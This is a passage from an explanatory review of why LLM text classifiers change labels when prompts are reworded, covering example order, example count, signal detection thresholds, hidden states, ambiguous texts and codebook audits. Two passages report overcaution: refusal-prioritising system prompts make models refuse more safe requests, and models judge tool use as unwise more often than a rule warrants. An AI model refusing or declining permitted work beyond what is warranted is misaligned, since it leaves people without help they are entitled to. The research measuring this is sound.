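They also tried 128 orders on labelled development texts to find a good one. In classification, the order that did best on these texts reached about 99% of the accuracy of the order that was best on the test set. About 250 development texts were enough. However, good orders were specific to the data, and the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than an average order on another set.

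The order of the examples can have a small effect on average but a large one for a particular model or task. Szczęsny and colleagues found that the average F1 score across four tasks varied by only 1.0 to 2.7 points between arrangements of the same balanced examples, depending on the model. But Llama 3.1 8B's score on sarcasm detection varied by 7.2 points, from 0.706 to 0.778. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) gave six open models ten examples of toxic posts and ten of harmless ones. On a dataset of offensive tweets, Llama 3 8B had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 0.690 when the harmless examples came first and the toxic ones last. Shuffling the same examples lowered it to 0.546. The same change lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score only from 0.678 to 0.671.

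Order seems to matter most when there are two labels and few examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which tests the detection of illicit promotion online, found this pattern, and the effect of reordering shrank as the number of examples grew. Accuracy was lower when examples were grouped by label than when they were mixed. The false positive rate also changed markedly depending on whether the last example before the text was illicit or harmless. This is the bias towards the last label that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

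Example order had no clear effect in some tests. In *TaskVICL* (2026), a study of image classification with a Qwen model, reordering four examples changed accuracy by less than 0.7 points on two datasets, and none of the differences was clearly above zero. The examples were the images most similar to the one being classified, so they may have been useful in any order.

The position of the whole block of examples in the prompt can also matter. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) found that the best position varied with the task and the model, so no single position is a safe default.

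### How many examples are enough?

Weak models usually gain more from examples than strong ones. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing four examples. GPT-5.2 typically improved by 1–3%. On news topics, for instance, its macro-F1 rose from 86.69 to 88.06. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, often improved by more than 10%. But examples lowered its score by about 4% on TREC, the question-sorting task on which wording had a large effect.

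In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) gave five models up to eight examples and had them sort 200 news articles into four topics. The table shows the macro-F1 scores.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
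| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The gains for Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini are small enough to be chance on 200 articles, but the changes for the Llama models are too large to be chance. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly without examples and much better with one, while Llama 3.3 70B did worse with any number of examples.

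The number of examples doesn't fully explain these differences. With one, two or three examples, at least one of the four topics had no example, which may explain part of the early fall for the two larger Llama models. Missing topics can't explain all of the fall, because those models were still well below their zero-shot scores with eight examples, enough for two per topic. Dwivedi and Soni also listed the examples by topic, so the models may have chosen the last topic shown more often.

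Adding examples can improve performance up to a point and then reduce it. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) gave seven models up to 160 examples of software requirements and asked them to separate functional requirements, which specify what the software should do, from non-functional ones, such as speed or security. For each requirement to be classified, they retrieved the examples that shared the most distinctive words with it.

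On the larger of the two datasets, most models did best with about 5 to 20 examples. Beyond that, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B got gradually worse, DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral 7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start, and with more than 20 examples it either labelled everything "functional" or guessed at random.

The models differed more when sorting requirements into twelve categories. The performance of both Llama models and Gemma 3 4B fell sharply as the number of examples grew. The two GPT models maintained their performance, and DeepSeek-V3 was still improving between 120 and 160 examples.

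Tang and colleagues attribute the declines to models' limited ability to handle long prompts. But they added examples in order of similarity, so each extra example resembled the text less than the one before, which could also explain the declines. All seven models are now fairly old, and the 5-to-20 range may not hold for newer ones. The general advice is to test several numbers of examples, including zero.

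### Examples can break the answer format

Adding examples can make a model give answers that a parser cannot read, as rewording did in Maiti and Chowdhury's tests. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 texts about election misinformation into six kinds of manipulation, such as "conspiracy" and "trolling". They ran each text six times under each of three prompts, and marked it "inconclusive" if none of its six runs produced a valid label followed by an explanation.

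The zero-shot prompt left 13 of the 900 texts (1.4%) inconclusive. Adding two examples per category raised that to 476 (52.9%). Of these inconclusive results, 337 were format failures, such as writing "Classification: Conspiracy" where the parser expected "Conspiracy" followed by an explanation. A more tolerant parser would have accepted some of them. Other inconclusive results were answers such as "None" or "Not applicable", which may have been reasonable because the six categories did not include one for non-manipulative texts.

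A third prompt, which added definitions, guiding questions and one worked example per category, left only 44 texts (4.9%) inconclusive. So simply including examples probably didn't cause the failures. How the examples were written, or what the prompt said about them, seems to have mattered more. FLARE doesn't compare the three prompts' accuracy, so it doesn't show which would label the texts best with a working parser.

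Dwivedi and Soni had a similar problem. With five examples, their first parser could not extract a label from 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers, and the model's macro-F1 was 0.256. A new parser raised that to 0.785. They attribute the failures to long-winded answers, but the first parser, as printed, would have found the label in the long-winded answer they give as an example, so the cause is unclear.

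Examples can also help a model follow the answer format. In Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco's tests, Qwen2.5 72B without examples failed to follow the format in up to 84% of cases. The researchers counted each failure as "not toxic", so some of the large gains from adding examples came from the model following the format rather than judging toxicity better.

### How examples draw the boundary of a category

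Examples can suggest a different boundary between labels from the one in the definition. Suppose the phone company keeps its definition of a complaint as a message that expresses dissatisfaction with a product or service, but adds six examples from its email inbox. The three complaints are long, angry emails about bills, and the three other messages are one-line questions. Dissatisfaction separates the two groups, but so do length, tone and topic. A model that follows the examples too closely may draw the boundary in the wrong place.

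| New message | By the definition | By resemblance to the examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No signal since Monday. Third time this year." | Complaint | Other, because it is short and calm |
| A long email thanking staff for correcting a bill | Other | Complaint, because it is long and about a bill |
| "Your app logs me out every day." | Complaint | Other, because it is one line and not about a bill |

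The examples lead the classifier to apply a narrower category than the definition states. Suppose 70 of the company's 120 complaints arrive by email and 50 by chat, where messages are short. If the classifier catches 60 of the email complaints and 15 of the chat complaints, its recall is 86% on email, 30% on chat and 62.5% overall. Testing it only on emails would therefore overstate its recall.

A better set would include a short, calm complaint, a long email that isn't a complaint, and messages from both channels. It would also include borderline cases, because furious complaints and neutral questions alone don't show how to label mild irritation. How far the examples shift the labels away from the written definition depends on the model.

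The same problem may also affect real tasks. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) gave five Llama models three examples for deciding whether a sentence argued for a position, against it or neither. The examples usually didn't improve on zero-shot prompts, and sometimes they made the results clearly worse. The researchers think their examples didn't represent the range of arguments in the data, and they suggest choosing examples to suit each group of arguments. They didn't test this explanation by trying other examples.

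Harder examples should help if easy ones leave the boundary between labels vague. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco tested this on five datasets of sexist, hateful or offensive posts, each labelled by several people. They used the annotators' disagreements to estimate each post's entropy, which is close to zero when the label is clear and reaches 0.693 when two labels are equally likely. They compared "difficult" examples, which had the highest entropy, with "ambiguous" ones near the median and with random ones.

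Ambiguous examples with the harmless posts first had the highest average macro-F1 across models and datasets, at 0.683. Random examples averaged 0.673 in the same order and 0.675 when shuffled, so choosing ambiguous examples gained only about one point. Having any examples mattered far more, since zero-shot prompts averaged 0.573, partly because of the format failures.

The word "ambiguous" is also misleading for four of the five datasets, where the median entropy was below 0.08 and examples near the median were mostly posts with clear labels. In the sexism dataset, where the median was 0.651, shuffled ambiguous examples beat shuffled random ones by 2.5 points on average (0.671 against 0.646). This gives some support for showing disputed cases, but each condition used a single set of twenty examples, and a gap that small could come from which posts were chosen. Repeating the comparison with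 several sets of each kind would show whether the advantage is real.

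## Why do prompts that mean the same give different labels?

Researchers have offered four explanations for prompt sensitivity. Rewording may make a classifier stricter or more lenient. The prompt may leave out information the model needs. A change a person would hardly notice may greatly alter the model's internal calculations. The text being classified may be ambiguous, so that any small change to the prompt can change its label. More than one explanation can hold for the same classifier, but they predict different patterns of changed labels.

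Random variation between runs doesn't fully explain the differences, as the earlier comparisons of rerunning with rewording showed. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models chose genes from a borderline list under two similar prompts. Each prompt gave highly stable results across repeated runs, but the two prompts led to different choices. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may partly have been following a real difference in the instructions.

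### A stricter or more lenient threshold

Suppose a model scores each customer message from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles a complaint, and labels it a complaint if the score reaches a threshold. The threshold is 0.50 under prompt C and 0.60 under prompt D. The scores below are invented.

| Message | Score | Prompt C | Prompt D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You've charged me twice and nobody answers the phone." | 0.93 | Complaint | Complaint |
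| "The app has logged me out again." | 0.71 | Complaint | Complaint |
| "I'm still waiting for my SIM card." | 0.56 | Complaint | Other |
| "Is the signal always this slow here?" | 0.52 | Complaint | Other |
| "How do I change my tariff?" | 0.08 | Other | Other |

The two messages with scores between the two thresholds change from complaint to other. Raising a threshold can only remove complaints, so no message can change the other way. The number of changed labels equals the drop in messages flagged as complaints, here 4 − 2 = 2. In practice, the threshold often stays at 0.5 and the new wording lowers every score, which has the same effect.

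Prompts A and B in the first section don't fit this pattern. Each flagged 100 messages, including 40 that the other didn't, so they disagreed on 80. A threshold shift can't produce that, so the two prompts must have ranked the messages differently.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, measures the two effects separately. Sensitivity (d′) describes how well a judge separates the two kinds of text, and the criterion (c) describes how much evidence the judge needs before saying yes:

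d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is recall, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary messages that the classifier flags. The function z converts a rate into a distance along the normal curve. Prompt A caught 50% of complaints and flagged 40 of 880 ordinary messages, or 4.5%. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.045) is −1.69, d′ is 1.69 and c is 0.85. A positive c means the classifier is biased toward answering no. A prompt with the same d′ and a c of 0 would catch 80% of complaints but also flag 20% of ordinary messages.

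Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used this method to study when models refuse requests. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight types of system prompt, including some that prioritized answering and others that prioritized refusing. Of the variation that other factors did not explain, prompt type explained 29% for the criterion but only 8% for sensitivity. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts.

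The average criterion was 0.302 under the refusal prompts and 0.553 under the answering prompts. A model with a d′ of 2.35 would refuse 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones at the first criterion, and 73% and 4% at the second. More specific instructions also made models refuse more, but did not reliably help them tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

These prompts differed in meaning, like the strict and lenient policies that Weng and colleagues tested. The results therefore show that a change of emphasis mostly moves the threshold, but not that switching between equivalent prompts does the same. The three newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also each tested on only about 30 requests.

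*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested some prompt changes that preserve meaning. Six open models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Each model was tested before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Swapping the order of the two options changed the criterion by 0.78 on average, but sensitivity by only 0.16. Before post-training, OLMo 2 labelled 89% of a set of chat messages as AI-written under one order and none under the other.

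Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, so an ideal judge's log-odds would rise by ln 16, or 2.77. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B's log-odds rose by 10.65 when the prompt gave the AI share first, and by 5.61 when it gave the human share first. Both wordings contain the same information, but putting the AI share first moved the threshold almost twice as far.

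A model's strictness can also persist when the prompt is reworded. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule determined the right answers. Of the 21 models whose criterion, or threshold for saying yes, they could estimate well, 18 said yes less often than the rule warranted. Nearly all the models they retested stayed cautious under five rephrasings.

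Some of that caution was only a bias toward answering "no". Dong and colleagues also reversed the question, asking for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant the tool was a good choice. For 4 of 16 models, this bias explained nearly all of the apparent caution. Rewording a question so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings could therefore change many of these models' labels without changing how they assess the evidence.

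A shifted threshold doesn't explain all the effects of wording. When Laubrock estimated how much post-training changed each model's sensitivity, the average effect was 0.43, but moving the question in front of the text changed the estimates by 0.30 on average. Some models were also worse than chance, leaning more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. A shifted threshold can't cause this, because it applies equally to every text and so doesn't change their order.

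### Instructions that leave out the task

Many early studies of prompt sensitivity used prompts that never described the task. For a film review, the prompt might contain only the review and a cue such as "Sentiment:", without telling the model to answer "positive" or "negative". Pecher and colleagues argue that this underspecification causes much of the reported sensitivity.

One study compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the possible labels. It tested five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, on three text classification datasets and four multiple-choice ones. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by an average of 20–30% across the minimal prompts and by 2–3% across the full ones. The full prompts raised average accuracy by only about 3%, so they mainly made the results more consistent.

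Full instructions did not always help. Every model did worse with them on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, and two of the models did worse on all three classification datasets. Most of these cases involved base versions of the models. Pecher and colleagues suspect that smaller or older models handle longer instructions badly.

Pecher and colleagues also found that prompts that gave the label words higher probabilities tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.757 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.337 for Llama 2 13B, which sometimes did well even when the label probabilities were low.

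To test whether the models had the answer internally, the researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the correct label from the numbers inside one layer of the model. If a probe succeeds where the model's own answer fails, the information is in the model but doesn't reach the output. On film reviews and news topics, probes on the middle and later layers did almost as well with minimal prompts as with full ones. On the multiple-choice tasks, probe accuracy was 10% lower on average with minimal prompts. Missing instructions therefore mostly interfered with the output on the simpler tasks, but also weakened the model's internal representation of the correct answer on the harder ones.

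Adding two examples per class gave the largest and most consistent improvement. It worked about as well as calibration. With Llama 3.1 8B, calibration was 1.5% better than the examples on film reviews but 8% worse on AG News. Combining the two methods added little, which suggests they fix the same problem.

Underspecification helps explain the dramatic early results on GPT-3, since Zhao and colleagues used minimal prompts. It explains less about carefully written prompts. Liu's 20 wordings of the question-sorting task all stated the task and listed the labels, yet GPT-4o mini's accuracy still varied by 26 points.

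Those prompts also didn't define the labels. The model had to decide what "entity" or "description" covered, and a label's name suggests a meaning of its own. Pecher and colleagues didn't test prompts with definitions, so their results don't show how much of the remaining variation definitions would remove.

### Small changes in wording, large changes inside the model

A person who reads "What kind of answer does this question call for?" and "Identify the type of answer" will probably understand them as the same task. A language model computes its answer from the hidden state **h**, the list of numbers in the first section's formula, and has no separate step that extracts the meaning and discards the wording. Two prompts give the same answer only if their hidden states are similar enough in the ways that affect the answer.

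Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, express this with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near one point by a straight line. Let **h**₀ be the hidden state for one prompt, **h**₁ the hidden state for a reworded one, and Δ**h** the difference between them. The gradient **g** measures how quickly the log probability of an answer *y* changes as the numbers in **h**₀ change. Then:

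log P(*y* | **h**₁) − log P(*y* | **h**₀) ≈ **g** · Δ**h**

The absolute value of the right-hand side is at most the length of **g** times the length of Δ**h**. If **g** has length 0.05 and Δ**h** has length 20, the log probability can change by at most about 1, so the probability can rise or fall by a factor of up to about 2.7. This limit is low only if rewording barely changes the hidden state or the answer barely depends on the hidden state.

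Liu and Chu measured the distance between prompts with the same meaning, and the gradient, at every layer of 11 small open models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to keep the limit on the change from rising. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread apart prompts that mean the same instead of grouping them as an image classifier would.

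That comparison isn't quite fair. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's numbers to a standard length but used the raw difference for language models, so some of the growth may come from the numbers getting larger overall. An image classifier also learns to treat all pictures of a cat alike, while a language model has to predict the next word, which can depend on the wording.

One prediction of this account is that edits that move the hidden state further should change the label more often. Liu and Chu measured how far each edit moved the hidden state, but not how many answers it changed. In most of their tests, spelling mistakes moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. This makes sense because a misspelt word often breaks into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym usually leaves the rest of the prompt intact. Their results on word order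 are unclear, since rearranging a prompt moves the hidden state further than replacing a word in the main text, but less far in an appendix.

Another prediction is that models with a higher limit should be more sensitive to rewording. Within each model family, models with a higher limit did tend to score higher on an existing measure of how often rewording changes whether an answer is correct.

Liu and Chu also ran a model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from a reworded prompt, and let the model finish. In Qwen1.5 4B, the log probability of the correct answer normally differed by 2.49 between the two prompts, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the gap to 1.66, and replacing it three-quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. They take this as proof that the difference in hidden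 states causes the sensitivity. But the result is unsurprising, because the intervention copies part of one run into the other, and a later copy leaves fewer layers in which the two can differ.

The account also has two weaknesses. A straight-line approximation works best for small changes, and a distance of 70 may not be small. And some of the 12 templates that Liu and Chu treat as equivalent ask for different things. Three tell the model to reply with A, B, C or D, and several others end after the last option without any cue to answer, so the probability that the next token is the correct letter should differ between them. Liu and Chu found that in most models the template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's score than the question did. Underspecification could account for part of the template's effect.

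By the formula in the first section, when the answer is "yes" or "no", the log of the ratio of their probabilities is (**w**ᵧₑₛ − **w**ₙₒ) · **h**, so rewording the prompt changes it by (**w**ᵧₑₛ − **w**ₙₒ) · Δ**h**. If that change is the same for every text, rewording has the same effect as shifting the threshold. If it differs from text to text, rewording can change how the texts rank and flip labels in both directions.

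Whether a rewording flips a text's label depends more on how close the text was to the decision boundary than on the size of the change. Suppose a rewording lowers the log ratio by 0.5 for every text. A text with a 60% probability of "yes" has a log ratio of 0.41, so its label flips to "no". A text with a 95% probability has a log ratio of 2.94 and keeps its label.

Laubrock's probes give further evidence that a model's answer can fail to reflect information in its hidden states. On short chat messages, probes separated human from AI texts with a median d′ of 1.35, while the models' own answers ranged from −1.09 to 0.28. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 1.73, so the clues were in the texts themselves. Laubrock examined two of the models more closely, comparing versions from before and after early post-training. Swapping hidden states between the versions halfway through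 the network transferred most of the difference in performance when the states came from the words after the text, but had no effect when they came from the text itself. Laubrock compared versions of a model, not wordings, but if the same holds when only the wording changes, rewording a question would affect how the model uses the text more than how it represents it.

### Texts with more than one reasonable label

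Some texts would get different labels from different people. If rewording the prompt changes a classifier's label for one of these texts, the reason may be that the text is borderline, and rewording the question might change people's labels too.

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open models the same reworded instructions for rating how offensive some texts were and identifying the emotion in others. Each person saw only one version of the instructions for a task, and ten people labelled each text under each version. The researchers compared the spread of labels under each reworded version with the spread under the original.

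Both people and models gave different answers when the set of labels changed. People were less affected than models by spelling mistakes and reversed label order. Still, on the offensiveness task, people's answers shifted significantly when the list ran from "very offensive" down to "not offensive at all". On the emotion task, they shifted when the labels contained spelling mistakes. Changing "or" to "and" in the list, or putting the labels in capitals, made no significant difference on either task.

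Some of the largest shifts in people's answers came from changes that a competent reader wouldn't call equivalent, such as replacing five named levels of offensiveness with a scale from 1 to 7. Those shifts are weak evidence of how brittle either people or models are.

The size of the human effect is hard to judge. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, people's labels differed from their answers to the original instructions by an average of 0.32, and the models' by 0.22. But the researchers had only ten human answers for each text and version of the instructions, compared with 100 from each model. Two groups of ten people would give somewhat different answers even to identical instructions, so part of the 0.32 is sampling noise. A second group of people using the original instructions would have shown how much. The standard deviation of these differences across versions is more informative.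 It was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so people's answers differed from the original ones by about the same amount whichever version they read, while the size of the models' difference depended heavily on the version.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) checked whether the same texts caused trouble for people and for models, which Li, Papay and Klinger had not done. They took a yes-or-no labelling task and 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. The three researchers and 13 models labelled the texts with the same codebooks. The researchers did not train together or discuss hard cases, so they probably disagreed with one another more often than a practised team would.

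The models agreed with human coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other. In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the coders' alpha was 0.28 and the models' alphas with them were between 0.29 and 0.44.

The models also disagreed with each other more often on the texts that divided the human coders. In the studies with higher human agreement, two models picked at random would give different labels to 7.5% of the texts on which all three coders agreed, and to 25% of those on which the coders disagreed. In a separate test, 165 crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that had divided the coders.

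The disputed texts were cases that the codebooks didn't settle. One task was to decide whether a speech presented climate change as a security threat, and a speaker from the Maldives had said that it threatened the country's survival. Another was to decide whether a parliamentary speech was emotive, and an MP had thanked a colleague for an effective campaign. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one of the codebooks, agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

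Researchers ran seven open models with 64 versions of each prompt, made by including or leaving out each of six parts, such as the definition and the classification rules. The table gives the chance that two randomly chosen versions label a text differently, combining the studies with high and low human agreement. Human coders disagreed on 395 of the 1,400 texts (28%).

| Model | Flip rate where coders agreed | Flip rate where coders disagreed | Share of all flips on texts where coders disagreed |
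| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5% | 17% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% | 12% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5% | 14% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 22% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6% | 14% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8% | 18% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 18% | 27% |

For six of the seven models, labels flipped two to four times as often on texts that people disagreed about. Mistral 7B was unstable on all the texts, so its flips don't help much in identifying ambiguous ones. Some prompts in this test included a definition and others didn't, so they weren't equivalent, and some of the flips are appropriate responses to different instructions. But a missing definition should matter most for borderline texts, so the pattern still fits the idea that their labels are easier to change.

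The results also suggest that ambiguity doesn't explain every flip. Even for GPT-OSS 20B, 41% of the flips were on texts that all three coders had labelled the same way. Some of those texts may still be ambiguous, since three people can agree by chance or overlook a second reading, but others are probably clear to people and unclear to the model.

### How much each explanation accounts for

Missing instructions seem to account for most of the very large swings. In Pecher and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, stating the task and the answer options removed about nine-tenths of the variation between prompts. But those tests used small models, and most people who build classifiers now state the task and the labels, so missing instructions explain more about older research than about current classifiers. They don't explain the swings among complete prompts, such as Liu's.

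Ambiguous texts probably account for a quarter to two-fifths of the label flips in the six steadier models that Nakamura and colleagues tested. The total would fall by that much if the labels of disputed texts flipped only as often as those of undisputed texts. The share could be larger in stronger models, which make fewer mistakes on clear texts, but Nakamura's team didn't run the 64 prompts on any commercial model.

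A classifier's strictness, meaning its threshold for flagging a text, is harder to measure. When two prompts differ in emphasis or in the order of the options, most of the change is in this threshold. A threshold shift can greatly change how many texts the classifier flags, even when it ranks them as well as before. There is little evidence on whether paraphrases that keep the emphasis and order also mainly shift the threshold.

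Liu and Chu's account describes the mechanism behind all of these causes, so it can apply to the same flips they explain. On its own, it doesn't predict which labels will change, because a large change in the hidden state may have no effect on the choice between two labels. It is most useful for flips that remain when the instructions are complete, the threshold hasn't moved and people agree on how to label the text, such as a flip caused by a spelling mistake that readers ignore but that alters the tokens.

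A single experiment could distinguish between the explanations. It would need several equivalent prompts, repeated runs of each prompt, label probabilities for every text, and labels from several people.

| Explanation | What would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Strictness | Labels change in one direction, and the changes disappear when the threshold under one prompt moves so that both prompts flag the same number of texts |
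| Missing instructions | The changes disappear when every prompt states the task, the labels and their definitions |
| Ambiguous texts | The changes are concentrated on texts that divide people, and people given the reworded instructions change their labels on the same texts |
| The model's response to surface details | The changes remain on texts that people label unanimously, after complete instructions and an adjusted threshold |

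The simplest of these checks is to count the changes in each direction, which requires only the labels from two prompts. If one prompt flags 130 messages, another flags 100, and they disagree on 34, then 32 changed from complaint to other and 2 changed the other way. A shifted threshold could explain nearly all of those changes. If they disagree on 110, at least 80 of the changes need another explanation. One-way changes don't prove that the threshold moved, because a new wording might affect only one kind of message, such as those about refunds. The label probabilities would help distinguish the two cases, since a moved threshold would change the labels of the messages whose scores were closest to it.

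## Does the classifier apply the written definition of a category?

A classifier that gives the same labels when someone rewords its prompt may be following the prompt's meaning, or it may be mostly ignoring the prompt. If it applies the written definition of a category, its labels should change when the meaning of that definition changes. Accuracy doesn't show whether they do, because the label's name, its definition and the examples usually all point to the same answer. A model that ignores a codebook's definition of "protest" can still label most protests correctly.

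Whether a classifier applies the written definition matters when that definition differs from the everyday meaning of the word. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, compare two sources of data on political events. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category, so the same rally should get different labels under the two codebooks. Human annotators who are unsure what counts will ask, but as Halterman and Keith (2026) point out in *What is a protest anyway?*, a language model can accept a vague concept without comment and return plausible labels.

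### Attaching each definition to a different label

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that tests definitions against label names on three political datasets: news reports of US protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos.

In one test, researchers moved every definition in a codebook to a different label, along with its clarifications and examples, but kept the definition's wording the same. The definition of a riot might now appear under "assassination". A model then labelled texts using the altered codebook. If human annotators had labelled a report of two crowds fighting as a riot, the answer "assassination" would match the definition, while "riot" would match the original label. Any other valid label would match neither, and a fourth category covers answers that the parser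 can't read.

The table gives results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged over ten rearrangements of the codebook. Each rearrangement used the same 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | Labels in the codebook | Matches the definition | Matches the original label | Matches neither | Unreadable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protests | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Political violence | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
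| Manifestos | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

Picking labels at random would match the definition on 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of texts, so Mistral-7B did little better than chance. On the protest data, it mostly kept giving the original labels. On the violence data, most of its answers matched neither the original label nor the new one. Some of these are ordinary mistakes, since its F1 score on this dataset was only about 0.55 with the correct codebook. But it had matched the original label far more often before the change, so the new definitions did affect its answers, without leading it to the new labels.

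The main audit covers only small models. In a shorter version with 200 texts per dataset, Mishra and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from 2024. It matched the definition on 24.5% of both the protest and the violence texts, compared with 16.5% and 6.0% for Mistral-7B on the same texts, but on none of the manifesto sentences. It kept the original label on 57.0% of the protest texts, 45.0% of the violence texts and 49.5% of the manifesto sentences, at least as often as Mistral-7B did. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Llama 3 8B matched the definition on 28.0% of the protest texts. The shorter version used a single rearrangement, and the results for Mistral-7B varied by several points from one rearrangement to another.

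### Training and similar examples raise accuracy in other ways

If a classifier scores badly, its users may fine-tune it by adjusting its parameters on labelled texts. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's F1 score on the violence data from 0.53 to 0.82 this way. However, a model can achieve such a gain by learning how past annotators labelled similar texts, without following the codebook more closely.

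The audit suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model the original labeling scheme without teaching it to apply the written definitions. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and repeated the test. Both models improved on every dataset under the correct codebook. Under the rearranged codebooks, they kept the original label more often than before fine-tuning in all six cases, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Both followed the definition less often on protests, and the only reliable increase was 2 points, for Llama on manifestos. All the training labels came from the original scheme, so training encouraged the models to learn that scheme and did little to encourage them to use the definitions.

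Another common way to raise accuracy is retrieval, in which a program finds the labelled texts most similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt as examples. Mishra and colleagues retrieved 8 examples for each manifesto sentence, 10 for each protest report and 20 for each violence report. They compared the result with nearest-neighbour voting, a much simpler method that gives the new text the most common label among the same examples, without using a language model to decide. The table shows F1 scores on the test sets, with Mistral-7B as the language model.

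| Dataset | Codebook only | Codebook and similar examples | Vote among the same examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifestos | 0.404 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
| Political violence | 0.548 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Protests | 0.658 | 0.677 | 0.649 |

On manifestos, retrieval raised the score by 0.147, and the vote alone achieved 0.111 of that gain, or about 75%. On the violence data, the vote alone achieved 93% of the gain. Across both datasets' development and test sets, the share ranged from 74% to 93%. Mishra and colleagues left the protest data out of this calculation because retrieval raised the score so little there.

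The language model contributed most when the retrieved examples disagreed. In the quarter of manifesto sentences where the two leading labels had the most similar support, Mistral-7B was right 48% of the time and the vote 29%. When all the examples had the same label, the vote was right 94% of the time and Mistral-7B 83%. Llama 3.3 70B beat the vote by 0.056 on manifestos and 0.046 on violence, more than Mistral-7B did. Some of the gain on manifestos came from examples in the same document as the sentence. When Mishra and colleagues excluded these, Mistral-7B's score fell from 0.551 to 0.483. The lower score is probably closer to what the model would get on a new party's manifesto.

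### Relabelled examples redirect the answers

Examples in the prompt affect more than the score. Mishra and colleagues kept the retrieved texts and their order but swapped two labels. For instance, every protest example was labeled "rally" and every rally example "protest". Among the texts that the model had previously given either label, they counted how many switched to the other. Some prompts contained only the examples, while others also included the original codebook, which contradicted the swapped labels.

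| Labels exchanged | Mistral-7B, examples only | Mistral-7B, with codebook | Llama 3.3 70B, examples only | Llama 3.3 70B, with codebook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare and environmentalism (manifestos) | 45% | 26% | 71% | 9% |
| Protest and rally | 64% | 44% | 69% | 20% |
| Assassination and terrorism | 70% | 65% | 89% | 79% |

Min and colleagues found that random labels in the examples did little harm, but the swapped labels here were consistent, so the examples taught a wrong rule. The codebook protected the larger model well on two tasks and hardly at all on the third. The prompts with a codebook also listed the valid labels, so the definitions may not account for all of the protection.

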